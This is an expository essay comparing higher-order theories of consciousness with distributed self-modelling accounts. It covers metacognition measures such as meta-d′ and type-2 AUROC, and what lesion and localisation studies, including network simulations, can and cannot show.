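# Testing higher-order theories of consciousness against distributed self-modelling accounts

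## Two kinds of theory and the measures used to test them

According to higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only if the system represents itself as being in that state. To see an apple consciously, for example, a brain must register both the apple and the fact that it is seeing one. In distributed self-modelling accounts, consciousness also depends on a system's knowledge of itself, but many interacting parts jointly hold a model of the whole system, and none of them is a dedicated monitor.

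The two kinds of theory predict different experimental results. Many higher-order theorists place the monitoring in particular brain regions, above all the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. If they are right, an injury there could remove a person's awareness of seeing without impairing the seeing itself. If the self-knowledge is instead distributed throughout the processing, no single injury should separate the two so cleanly. Researchers have looked for a clean separation in patients with brain damage, volunteers under magnetic stimulation, monkeys, rats and artificial networks.

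In this debate, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness. *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness*, by Brown, Lau and LeDoux, explains this in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's terms, as there being "something that it is like" for the creature to be in the state. Neither kind of theory is about the separate matter of being awake and responsive.

### The transitivity principle

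When someone looks at a red patch, cells in their visual cortex respond and the brain forms a first-order state, a representation of something in the world. A brain can do a good deal with a first-order state without having any experience. People with blindsight, which follows damage to the primary visual cortex, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field, yet they can detect targets there and tell them apart at rates above chance.

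Higher-order theorists think these people lack awareness of their own seeing. They rely on the transitivity principle, which holds that a state is conscious only if the subject is in some way aware of being in it. On this principle, a person who is in no way aware of seeing red has no conscious experience of red, whatever the visual cortex is doing. *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* states the further condition that this awareness must not arise, or must not seem to arise, through inference or observation. If a man works out from his clenched jaw that he must be angry, that thought does not make his anger conscious.

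The principle separates higher-order theories from two rivals. According to recurrent processing theory, feedback loops within the sensory areas are enough for experience. According to global workspace theory, a state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to systems for memory, speech and planning. Brown and colleagues count both as first-order theories. A broadcast spreads essentially the same signal to more places and need not add a representation about that signal.

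An old objection is that the principle leads to a regress. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of theories of consciousness, presents the objection as a dilemma. If the higher-order representation must itself be conscious, it needs a further representation about it, and so on without end. If it need not be conscious, the theory must explain how an unconscious state can make another state conscious. Higher-order theorists take the second option. They hold that the higher-order representation normally stays unconscious, and that a person becomes conscious of it only through deliberate introspection, which adds another representation. This stops the regress but leaves open whether the theory explains why there is any experience at all, which lesion studies won't settle.

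### Four higher-order theories

The American philosopher David Rosenthal gave the principle its best-known form in the 1980s. In his higher-order thought theory, the awareness is a thought, roughly "I am seeing red", that arises automatically. The theory requires a brain that can form such thoughts, with at least simple concepts for mental states. To the objection that this demands too much of an infant or a monkey, Brown and colleagues reply that higher-order theorists have lean notions of both "thought" and "I" in mind, and that some of them locate the monitoring well below anything a person would recognise as thinking. The philosophical argument does not specify where in the brain higher-order thoughts occur, although Rosenthal and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau have together pointed to the prefrontal cortex.

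In Lau's own theory, perceptual reality monitoring, the brain needs a way to distinguish between different sources of sensory activity. Sensory areas are active when light reaches the eye, but also when a person imagines something, and they produce random activity all the time. *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles* summarises Lau's proposal that a prefrontal mechanism classifies activity in sensory areas as either noise or the result of real stimulation, and that a first-order state becomes conscious when it is classified as real. If the mechanism classifies noise as real, the person hallucinates. The theory requires this mechanism to have access to sensory areas, but not to hold any copy of what they represent.

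The philosopher Richard Brown argues for the "higher-order representation of a representation" (HOROR) theory. In this theory, a higher-order state represents a first-order state as a representation and includes that state's content, possibly in another format. The higher-order state determines what the experience is like for the person. The theory therefore requires brain areas outside early sensory processing that can hold as much detail as the experience has. Brown and his co-authors usually associate higher-order representations with the prefrontal cortex.

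The most explicit version is mathematical. Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, treats a report such as "I saw it" as the result of an inference that the brain makes about its own perceptual model. The model has two kinds of variable. W stands for what is out there, for instance a patch tilted left or right. A stands for whether anything is there at all. Given sensory data x, the brain estimates A by adding up over every possible content:

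P(A | x) ∝ P(A) × Σ<sub>W</sub> P(W | A) P(x | W)

A small example shows how this scheme can separate detecting a stimulus from identifying it. Here x consists of two numbers, the evidence for a left tilt and the evidence for a right tilt. In one of Fleming's simulations, a left-tilted patch produces 1.5 and 0.5 on average, a right-tilted patch 0.5 and 1.5, and an empty screen 0.5 and 0.5, each with random noise of variance 1. Suppose x is 1 and 0 on one trial, and that presence and absence were equally likely beforehand, as were left and right tilts. The formula gives a probability of about 0.41 that a patch is present, so the model reports "unseen". But if a patch is present, the model gives a probability of 0.73 that it tilts left. An observer built like this would say that the screen was blank and still guess the tilt well above chance, which is roughly what happens in blindsight.

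Fleming suggests that populations of neurons in the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex (towards the top and back of the head) carry the variable A. Silencing them should disrupt reports of awareness but spare the ability to tell left from right. His theory also requires activity in the prefrontal cortex when a person actively decides that nothing was there. Global workspace theory predicts that the area will be quiet in that case, because nothing has entered the workspace. Fleming's modest aim is to explain reports of awareness. He calls the claim that the same mechanism underlies awareness itself a stronger reading of the model.

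### Rich and sparse representations, and what happens when they are wrong

These four theories disagree about how much the higher-order representation contains. A rich representation repeats the full content of the experience, such as the redness and tilt of a red, tilted bar, while a sparse one only tags a first-order state, for example as reliable or as real. *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (Peters and Azimi Asrari, 2025) ranks the theories by their number of dimensions. Fleming's theory has one dimension, signal strength. Perceptual reality monitoring has two, signal strength and whether the source is real or imagined. HOROR adds the first-order content to these. Higher-order thought theory also belongs at the rich end, since the thought re-describes what the person sees.

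One problem for rich theories is that a glance at a busy street takes in a lot of detail, but people cannot think very many thoughts at once. One reply is that the thoughts can be relational ("this is bluer than that"), so fewer are needed. Another is that nobody knows how much processing such a thought takes. Sparse theories avoid this problem but have a different drawback. A tag contains no colours or shapes, so the first-order state has to supply them, and experience then depends on both the tag and the first-order state.

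Rich and sparse theories make very different experimental predictions. If a rich theory is right, the colour and shape that a person experiences should be recoverable from activity in the higher-order region, and damage there should be able to change the details of an experience. If a sparse theory is right, the region represents little more than that something is present or real, and damage there should affect whether things seem present or real without changing their details.

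A state that represents another state can misrepresent it. *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* calls misrepresentation mild when the first-order state exists but the higher-order state describes it inaccurately, say as a state of seeing green when it is a state of seeing red, and radical when the first-order state does not exist. Rosenthal and Brown accept both possibilities. They hold that the higher-order state determines what the experience is like, so a person with the thought "I am seeing red" and no visual state of red would have the same experience as someone who really sees red. Critics answer that this view breaks the transitivity principle, because in the radical case there is an experience but no state that the subject is aware of being in, which leaves it unclear which state is the conscious one.

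A theorist's answer here affects how to interpret the lesion evidence. Someone who allows radical misrepresentation must expect that higher-order activity alone can produce an experience, even when the visual cortex is not working. That is harder to make sense of under perceptual reality monitoring, because a tag that points at nothing contributes no colour or shape. Fleming describes his own view as a variant of "joint determination", in which both levels contribute to the experience, and he leaves it to experiment to determine how much detail each carries.

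### Self-models with no dedicated monitor

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, set out the best-known self-model theory in *Being No One* (2003). A brain that models the world has to include itself in the model. Chandaria and colleagues describe the resulting self-model as a representation of being one distinct, unified entity that owns its parts, directs attention and persists through time. In Metzinger's account, this model is also transparent, meaning that the system cannot recognise it as a model and so takes itself to be the self that the model depicts. The model draws on information from all over the brain, including the position of the limbs, the state of the heart and gut, and the sense of having started a movement. Metzinger's theory does not require a separate organ to inspect this information.

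*Consciousness in active inference* distributes the self-model even more explicitly. It describes the self-model as the system's estimates of how well its actions turn out as expected. The system makes these estimates at many levels, from the correction of a single reach to a general sense of how much control it can expect over its surroundings.

*A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) presents the most ambitious recent account of this kind. It builds on predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct itself. Active inference is the version in which a creature can also reduce errors by acting. Both weight each error by its precision, which is the inverse of the noise expected in that signal. A driver in fog, for example, should rely less on sight and more on memory of the road.

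Laukkonen and colleagues set three conditions, which *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reads as jointly necessary. First, the system must simulate a world model, and it can know or act on only what is in that model. Second, candidate interpretations must compete to enter the model, and the winners are those that cohere with the rest of it and reduce uncertainty in the long run. The third condition is "epistemic depth", which means that the system shares its beliefs recurrently, so that the world model feeds back into the process that generates it. Chandaria and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the theory, compare this to hearing one's own voice or to feedback through a microphone. The world model then contains the knowledge that it exists. This is meant to differ from self-consciousness because no inner observer does the knowing; in the abstract's words, "the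 world model knows itself non-locally".

In *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Laukkonen cites states in which people lose consciousness as evidence for the loop. Some experienced meditators can briefly make themselves lose consciousness, and correlations between their brain regions break down when they do. He says that general anaesthetics such as propofol have the same effect. This fits the theory, but it would fit global workspace theory equally well, and also any higher-order theory that requires the prefrontal cortex to receive signals from sensory areas. Laukkonen calls the loop the hardest of the three conditions to test.

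### Is the hyper-model a monitor?

To make the loop precise, Laukkonen and colleagues add a hyper-model, whose variables encode and control the weighting rules for all layers of inference. This amounts to a running estimate of how far to trust each part of the system's own processing. Peters and Azimi Asrari define a higher-order representation as one that is about a first-order representation, for instance about its reliability. An estimate of precision is an estimate of reliability, so the hyper-model is a higher-order representation by that definition. A theory that looked like an alternative to higher-order theories therefore has a higher-order representation at its centre.

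A separate metacognitive module is narrower, though. It is a part that monitors other processing, is necessary for that monitoring, and can fail without damaging what it monitors. The hyper-model sets the weights that perception uses. If it failed, the driver in fog would keep trusting their eyes too much or too little, so perceptual judgements should suffer along with the system's knowledge of itself. This joint failure distinguishes the beautiful loop from a theory like Fleming's, on which a person can lose awareness reports but still discriminate stimuli.

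How the brain would implement the hyper-model is much less clear. In the interview Laukkonen describes it as "a layer of inference — or a parameter" added to the hierarchy. The difference matters here because a layer with its own variables might sit in one spot, where a lesion could reach it, whereas a lesion could not cut out a setting that every level carries. In a related model of attention and mind-wandering, Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues add a further level for meta-awareness, which adjusts precision below it. Laukkonen says in the same interview that consciousness is a distributed process which nobody will find in a particular region. That is his expectation about brains, but a small nucleus that set precision for the whole cortex would seem to fit the verbal description of the hyper-model equally well.

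### Theories in between

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano holds that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention, the attention schema, much as the body schema is a simplified model of the limbs. In an argument of his that Fleming quotes, a system that holds only information about an apple can answer questions about the apple, but has nothing to report when asked whether it is aware of the apple. The attention schema looks like a higher-order representation, but it represents a process, attention, and only crudely. Researchers have built artificial agents with an attention schema, so this is one of the few theories discussed here that can be tested by deleting the proposed mechanism. Fleming gives a model of attention a smaller role, as one source of evidence about whether something was seen.

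*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) identifies an idea that Graziano shares with Rosenthal and Metzinger, which it calls self-indexing. In self-indexing, some state or model represents a process or state as belonging to the system itself. They disagree about what else consciousness requires.

Axel Cleeremans, a Belgian psychologist, argues in his "radical plasticity thesis" that the brain learns to be conscious. Through experience it learns to re-describe its own activity, and these re-descriptions are the higher-order representations, though they are not thoughts. In a simple demonstration, one artificial network performs a task while a second receives information about the first's performance and produces confidence ratings. Fleming, Dolan and Frith (2012), in *Metacognition*, report that the ratings in such a pair become accurate only gradually during training. Brown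 and his co-authors rightly count Cleeremans as a higher-order theorist, but this sort of learning could in principle occur wherever one network has access to another.

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel holds that a conscious experience of red represents both red and itself, without a second state. Brown (2019), in *Consciousness, Higher-Order Theories of*, classifies views that place both contents in one state as joint determination, and notes that they disagree about misrepresentation. Radical misrepresentation, in which the represented state does not exist, seems impossible on Kriegel's view because a state must exist to represent itself.

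### Whether it is a distinct state, and whether it is in one place

Kriegel's view brings out two questions that people often treat as one. The first is whether the higher-order representation is a different state from the first-order state or an aspect of it. The second is whether one place in the brain carries the higher-order representation or many do.

The answers to the two questions can vary independently. A company's annual accounts are distinct from the sales they describe, even if forty branches each wrote a page. A sentence that mentions its own length sits in one place on the page, and no second sentence describes it. The table gives each theory's position on both questions and what the self-directed representation contains.

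| Theory | What the representation contains | A distinct state? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order thought theory | The first-order content, as a thought | Yes | Open in principle, usually prefrontal |
| Perceptual reality monitoring | A tag for real, imagined or noise | Yes | Prefrontal |
| HOROR | The first-order content, possibly reformatted | Yes | Usually prefrontal |
| Higher-order state space | The probability that something is there | Yes | Prefrontal and parietal |
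| Radical plasticity thesis | A learned re-description | Yes | Open |
| Kriegel's self-representation | The object and the state itself | No | Open |
| Attention schema theory | A simplified model of attention | Yes | Open |
| Metzinger's self-model | The system as a whole | Part of the world model | Many places |
| Beautiful loop theory | The world model and its precision settings | No for the loop, unclear for the hyper-model | Many places |

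Most arguments from brain damage, including one by the philosopher Benjamin Kozuch against higher-order theories, concern where the higher-order representation is located. A patient who loses prefrontal tissue but keeps normal visual experience is evidence against theories that place the representation in that tissue. Such a case does not rule out Rosenthal's theory, because the higher-order thoughts it proposes could be elsewhere. Evidence that the higher-order representation is distinct from the first-order state would be a signal that changes while the first-order state stays the same, or stays the same while the first-order state changes. Brain recordings are better suited to finding such a signal, and the ETHOS project is using them to compare higher-order theories with one another.

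The location of higher-order processing in the brain is also less settled than the theories' reputation suggests. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) points out that the confidence signals found so far in animals lie in parietal and orbitofrontal circuits, and contrasts these with the prefrontal circuits that higher-order theorists usually invoke. The contrast is slightly overdrawn, since the orbitofrontal cortex is anatomically part of the prefrontal cortex. Fleming warns that some silencing experiments may find no effect, because the frontal and parietal network is flexible and one region may compensate for the loss of another. This is reasonable, but the more redundancy there is, the harder it is to distinguish a higher-order theory from a distributed one by disabling brain regions.

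### Measuring metacognition

Experimenters cannot measure a higher-order representation directly, so they measure metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, usually through confidence ratings. For example, a subject judges whether a faint patch tilts left or right, then rates how sure they are. If the high ratings fall mainly on correct answers, the subject's monitoring is good.

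Confidence tasks test the theories only indirectly, for two reasons. First, Fleming and colleagues point out that a judgement about one's own decision need not involve a representation of that decision. A brain could base both the answer and the confidence on the same evidence about the stimulus, with stronger evidence producing higher confidence. A monkey that declines hard trials may be doing only this. Second, Brown and colleagues insist that most higher-order theorists do not equate consciousness with metacognition. These theorists use confidence tasks because consciousness and metacognition seem to share brain mechanisms, and many still regard a verbal report of awareness as the better sign of a conscious state.

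The measures come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under noise. First-order performance has the measure d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose a subject views 100 screens with a faint patch and 100 without one, and says "yes" to 80 of the former and 20 of the latter. The hit rate is 0.80 and the false-alarm rate 0.20. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84, d′ comes to about 1.68. A d′ of zero means guessing. The point of the formula is to separate sensitivity from a mere readiness to say yes. A more liberal subject with 0.90 hits and 0.34 false alarms has a d′ of about 1.69, practically the same eyesight with a different habit of answering. For left against right the procedure is the same, with "left" in the role of "yes".

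Meta-d′, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012, puts confidence on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer, one who loses no information between the answer and the rating, would need to produce the subject's pattern of confidence. Our first subject has a d′ of 1.68 and no bias towards either answer. An ideal observer with that d′ who reports high confidence on 55% of correct trials would report it on only about 16% of errors. If the subject instead reports high confidence on 55% of correct trials and 34% of errors, their meta-d′ is 0.84, because an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.84 would produce that pattern.

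Metacognitive efficiency is meta-d′ divided by d′, here 0.84 / 1.68 = 0.5, so the confidence ratings reflect about half of the sensitivity behind the answers. An efficiency of 1 means that they reflect all of it. Values above 1 can occur, for instance when a subject notices a mistake just after pressing the button.

Type-2 AUROC is a simpler measure, the probability that a randomly chosen correct trial received higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. Suppose a subject gave confidence ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 on two correct trials, and 0.7 and 0.3 on two errors. There are four pairs of a correct trial and an error, and the correct trial has the higher rating in all of them except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75. Ties count as half. Chance is 0.5, and perfect separation is 1.

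Type-2 AUROC is simple, but it also depends on how well the subject does the task. With ratings of only "high" and "low", the subject with the efficiency of 0.5 has an AUROC of about 0.60. A second person who sees less well (a d′ of 0.84) but monitors perfectly (an efficiency of 1) has the same AUROC, if that person uses "high" as often on correct trials as the first subject does. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) reports only type-2 AUROC when it predicts what an artificial agent should lose along with its self-model. A comparison based on that measure alone is fair only if first-order performance stayed the same.

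## What removal and localisation tests can and cannot show

Most of the evidence in this debate comes from removal studies, in which researchers test what a brain or artificial network can no longer do after losing a part. In localisation tests, they look for where a system carries a given kind of information. Both are easy to over-interpret once the results are in, because an ingenious theorist can make a theory fit almost any patient's symptoms. It is safer to work out beforehand what each possible result would mean.

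### Five possible results

Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain part of the brain does the monitoring, and finds people who have lost that part. She gives them several tasks, such as judging tilts, recognising words from a list and comparing sounds, and asks how sure they are of each answer. There are five possible results, not counting mixtures of them.

In a general loss, confidence no longer tracks correctness on any task, although the answers are as accurate as ever. If a single module monitors every task, damaging it should cause this loss. If there are several specialised monitors, such as one for vision and one for memory, the loss should occur only when the damage reaches all of them or something they all depend on. The loss is harder to explain if the self-model is distributed, because damage to any one part should not affect every task.

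In a selective loss, confidence stops tracking correctness on one kind of task, such as visual tasks, but remains normal on others. Specialised monitors in the brain would naturally produce this pattern.

In a graded decline, confidence becomes less informative as the damage gets larger, wherever the damage is. Increasingly large injuries to a single module would also produce a smooth decline, so researchers have to compare injuries of similar size in different places before counting the result as evidence for a distributed self-model.

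Removing a part may also cause no loss. Distributed accounts lead us to expect this when the injury is small, but it could also mean that the researcher picked the wrong part.

In a joint loss, answers and confidence get worse together, and metacognitive efficiency (meta-d′ divided by d′) is needed to tell whether monitoring is also impaired. If a person's d′ and meta-d′ both fall from 2 to 1, their efficiency is still 1. They see less well and their confidence reflects it, as it might if their glasses were dirty. If meta-d′ falls to 0.5 instead, efficiency has halved, and the damage has impaired both seeing and monitoring. We would expect this second pattern if the same parts do both jobs, as with the precision-setting hyper-model in beautiful loop theory.

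| Result | Single module | Several specialised monitors | Distributed self-model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General loss | Predicted | Possible if the damage reached all of them or a shared connection | Hard to explain unless the part was a major hub |
| Selective loss | Counts against it, unless the damage only cut the module off from one task | Predicted | Possible if parts specialise to some degree |
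| Graded decline, wherever the damage is | Counts against it | Counts against them | Predicted |
| No loss | The module is elsewhere or has a backup | The monitors are elsewhere or have backups | Expected after small injuries |
| Joint loss, with lower efficiency | Counts against a separate module in that place | Counts against a separate monitor in that place | Expected where perception and the self-model share parts |

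None of these results is decisive alone. Even a general loss could occur without a dedicated monitor. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a person with a damaged knee who can walk normally but not run. Running uses the same knee as walking but demands more of it. Rating one's confidence in an answer may likewise demand more of the brain than answering does, if only because a person has to keep the answer in mind while judging it.

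The usual remedy is to look for a double dissociation, which here requires a second person who sees badly but whose confidence tracks correctness as well as their eyesight allows. Someone with cloudy lenses should qualify. Together, the two people would show that something contributes to confidence without contributing to the answers, though not that it is a dedicated monitor.

### The locality assumption

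Anyone who infers the function of a missing part from a patient's deficits assumes that the undamaged components of the mind still work as they did before the damage. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, calls this the locality assumption and argues that it is probably false in general, because the components interact and their processing is graded and distributed.

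One of Farah's three examples, prosopagnosia, bears closely on the question of consciousness. People with prosopagnosia cannot recognise faces, but some show signs of recognition on indirect tests. One interpretation is that their visual system for faces is intact but disconnected from the systems needed for consciousness. A higher-order theorist might welcome this as a case of a first-order state without a higher-order representation.

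Farah, O'Reilly and Vecera (1993), in *Dissociated overt and covert recognition as an emergent property*, tested another explanation of covert recognition, that the face system is damaged but retains some knowledge. They built a simple network that recognised faces, then lesioned the part that stood for visual processing. The damaged network still showed covert recognition on three quite different tasks. A first-order state that seems intact but unmonitored may therefore be a weakened first-order state.

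Locality can also fail because a prefrontal injury might impair seeing indirectly, by disrupting the signals that the prefrontal cortex sends back to sensory areas. In one patient, electrical stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex caused unresponsiveness. Kozuch (2021) points out in *Underwhelming force* that stimulation this intense could plausibly disrupt connected sensory areas as well.

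Giving up the locality assumption does not, however, show that the brain has a distributed self-model. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994), a reply to Farah, points out that many neuropsychologists had already given up the assumption without adopting distributed representations. Components can influence one another and still have different functions. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman (1997), in *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?*, go further and question in what sense Farah's own models violate the assumption.

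### Double dissociation without modularity

The psychologist David Plaut thought Farah had criticised the wrong assumption. In *Parallel distributed-processing challenges the strong modularity hypothesis, not the locality assumption* (1994), he argued that distributed networks challenge the belief in strict modules. He published his best-known evidence a year later.

CAV, a patient with a reading disorder, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Another such patient, PW, could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. This looks like a double dissociation, and the traditional inference is that the brain has separate components for the two kinds of word.

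Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that produces a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words without having a separate component for each. The network had learned to read 40 words by turning letters into meanings and meanings into sounds, and it had "clean-up" units that corrected rough meanings. In the network, as perhaps in people, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they relied more on the clean-up units, while abstract words relied more on the direct connections from the letters. Cutting the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, and cutting the connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words, although both kinds of word used both sets of connections.

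Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts the simulation but thinks the disagreement is largely about terminology, since the two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word and so could be called modules. This is a reasonable complaint about the literature on reading, which uses "module" in incompatible senses. It applies less to the claim that there is a separate metacognitive module, because such a module must be able to fail without damaging what it monitors. A pathway used for both answers and confidence, but more heavily for confidence, would not qualify.

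Plaut also found that lesions of the same size had different effects depending on which connections they happened to hit, and he warned against building theories on single patients. Malharin and colleagues later found similar variation in a simpler network with no hidden layer, in which letter units connected directly to meaning units and meaning units connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and cut between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. When they cut connections between letters and meanings, most of the 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage some showed the reverse. A researcher who saw one patient of each kind might infer separate modules for abstract and concrete words, although both patients had the same kind of damage.

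Juola and Plunkett (2000) reach a similar conclusion with a single-mechanism network in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. In their model, the apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. This explanation works best for mild and lopsided impairments, and is less convincing for a patient who has lost one ability completely and kept the other.

When Malharin and colleagues cut the connections among the meaning units instead, almost every simulated patient did worse on concrete words. Training had made those connections more important for concrete words, although nobody had designed them to specialise. Plaut and Behrmann (2011) propose that regions of the cortex similarly specialise by degree. The parts of a distributed self-model could do the same. If some parts contribute more to confidence about sights and others to confidence about memories, two patients could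 have opposite selective losses with no specialised monitor in either brain.

Nick Chater notes that even a single dissociation can challenge particular models, though he denies that the double dissociation can serve as a general rule for discovering the mind's structure. For example, a complete loss of confidence judgements across all tasks, with answers intact, would be hard to reproduce in a network where every unit contributes equally to answers and confidence.

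### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor chip in an early Atari games console. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall).

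Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were each needed by only one game. The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails when it needs an operation that is missing. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs would be wrongly classed as a "Donkey Kong transistor".

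The same mistake is possible with metacognition. A region whose loss impairs confidence judgements only on visual tasks may do some general job that, in the experiment, only those tasks required. A region whose loss impairs confidence judgements on every task may still not be a monitor, just as the 1,560 transistors are not a centre for video games. Finding no loss is also weaker evidence than it seems, since the transistors that could be removed without harm may be necessary for a game that nobody tested.

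The chip is an imperfect model of a brain, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge. It is much less redundant and cannot reorganise itself. They also concede that removing something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of functions, though they would not call this understanding. A rough division would be valuable here, because the question is whether monitoring can fail separately at all. Their experiment is a better argument against inferring a part's function from one deficit than against using lesions to look for separable functions.

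### Ten copies of a confidence signal

A simple calculation shows how redundancy affects removal studies. Suppose a brain has ten copies of a confidence signal. Each copy averages 1 after a correct answer and 0 after an error, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If the brain averages n copies, the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1/√n, which is 0.316 for ten copies. The table shows what happens as copies are lost and the brain averages the rest.

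| Copies left | Noise in the average | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.987 |
| 9 | 0.333 | 0.983 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.943 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.760 |
| 0 | No signal | 0.500 |

A single monitor with noise of 0.316 would perform as well as the ten copies, but removing it would lower the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.5. Losing one copy of ten would be nearly impossible to notice in a patient, and even losing half has a modest effect.

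The effect is smaller still if the copies share some of their noise, as they probably would in a brain where they all depend on the same sensory evidence. If the noise in any two copies has a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten copies has noise of 0.742 and the average of five has 0.775. The AUROC then falls only from 0.83 to 0.82, so a graded decline would look like no loss.

Now suppose that the brain relies mainly on one copy. It gives that copy a weight of 0.91 and each of the other nine a weight of 0.01, adds the weighted signals, and reports "sure" whenever the total exceeds 0.5. When intact, this brain reports "sure" after about 71% of correct answers and 29% of errors. Removing one of the nine minor copies changes almost nothing. But if the major copy is removed, the total after a correct answer averages only 0.09, with noise of 0.03, and almost never reaches 0.5. The patient is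 then unsure about everything, and a neurologist would reasonably conclude that a monitoring module had been lost.

A localisation test would suggest the opposite, because recordings from the intact brain would find the confidence signal in all ten places. Both observations would be accurate, since the information is in ten places but the brain relies heavily on only one. Researchers need both kinds of test to discover this arrangement.

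The nine surviving copies still contain plenty of information. If the brain lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.045, "sure" reports would follow about 93% of correct answers and 7% of errors, better than before the injury. For the deficit to last, the major copy would have to be more reliable than the others as well as more influential. If it had noise of 0.32 and the others had noise of 10 each, even the best use of the remaining nine would give an AUROC of only 0.58.

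Something similar happens in artificial networks. Bullinaria trained small networks on a set of regular and irregular mappings. In a network with 30 hidden units, a single contribution to an output was often larger than the total, because other contributions cancelled it, and removing it could change the output wildly. With 100 hidden units, few contributions were that large. He warns that individual units in a small network can act as modules, and that the double dissociations they produce tend to disappear in larger networks. Avoiding this problem can take tens or even hundreds of times as many units as the task requires.

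### Recovery and damaged connections

Brains change after an injury, usually over a long period. Kozuch describes how higher-order theorists have used this to explain why patients with prefrontal damage seem to see normally. They suggest that other regions may have taken over producing higher-order representations. If so, a patient tested a year after an operation could show no loss even if the removed part had once done all the monitoring.

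Kozuch doubts that recovery of this kind is common enough, because adults rarely recover completely from brain damage and injuries to the prefrontal cortex often leave lasting deficits. He also points out that higher-order theorists cite some prefrontal patients as evidence for their theory because those patients seem to have lost conscious experiences. If other regions had taken over, these patients would have lost nothing and could not support the theory. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims both recovery and loss in the same patients, but it doesn't show that recovery never happens. Testing people soon after surgery and again months later would help, as would methods that silence a region for a few minutes.

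Injuries also cut the fibres that connect one region to another. A monitor that no longer receives signals from the visual cortex cannot judge visual answers, even if the monitor is unharmed. A selective loss could therefore occur even if a single module does all the monitoring. If the cut instead separates the monitor from the systems that control speech and movement, the patient may still monitor everything but be unable to show it, which would look like a general loss. The dissociations in Plaut's network came from cutting connections, so damage to fibres can produce them just as damage to a region can. A brain scan that shows only which tissue has died can therefore mislead researchers about which damage caused the loss.

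### A theory's core and its anatomical add-on

The core of higher-order theory is the transitivity principle. Lau and Brown's *The Emperor's New Phenomenology?* attributes it to most if not all versions of the theory, though they implement it differently. The principle doesn't specify a location in the brain, so placing the representation in the prefrontal cortex is an additional anatomical claim.

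Popular accounts often merge the claim that part of the brain must check on visual processing with a claim about where that part is. For example, *Testing predictions of first order and higher order theories of consciousness*, Templeton World Charity Foundation's description of experiments it funds, says that the part is "specifically the prefrontal cortex".

Kozuch separates higher-order theories from claims about where in the brain higher-order representations are produced. He defines an integral area as any area that is necessary for conscious experience because it produces the required higher-order representations, and he allows that there could be several such areas, or a network of them. His best-known argument also needs the assumption that these representations depend on the prefrontal cortex. Byrd's *Higher-order Thought v. Higher-order Cortex* reports that Kozuch argued at a conference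 that prefrontal damage should cause obvious deficits in consciousness if higher-order theories are true. Since it doesn't, he concluded, many higher-order theories are false. The neuroscientist Liad Mudrik replied that higher-order states might arise from changing relationships between several cortical regions.

Mudrik's reply is logically sound. The prediction follows from higher-order theory and the prefrontal location together, so if it fails, at least one of them is false, but we can't tell which from the failure alone. Evidence that many regions jointly carry the higher-order representations would refute the combination of higher-order theory and a single location, but not the transitivity principle, because a pattern of activity across the whole cortex could still represent that the person is seeing red.

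Losing the add-on still has a cost. Suppose someone gives higher-order theory a 50% chance of being true, and an 80% chance, if it is true, that the prefrontal cortex produces all the higher-order representations. A perfect experiment then shows that experience survives without the prefrontal cortex. If that result was certain in case the theory is false, the probability of the theory is now

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.17

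For someone who had given the location only a 40% chance, the theory's probability would fall to about 0.38. The more a theorist has relied on a location, the more a failure there should reduce confidence in the theory. If the theorist then proposes another region for the representations and that fails too, confidence should fall again.

### What the loss of higher-order representations should be like

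The five results in the table concern metacognition. Kozuch has worked out in detail what should happen to experience itself when an integral area is damaged. He first distinguishes a change of content from an absence of content. A person who sees green where they used to see red has as much experience as before. But if the higher-order representation of the red disappears and nothing replaces it, the theory implies that the person experiences no colour there.

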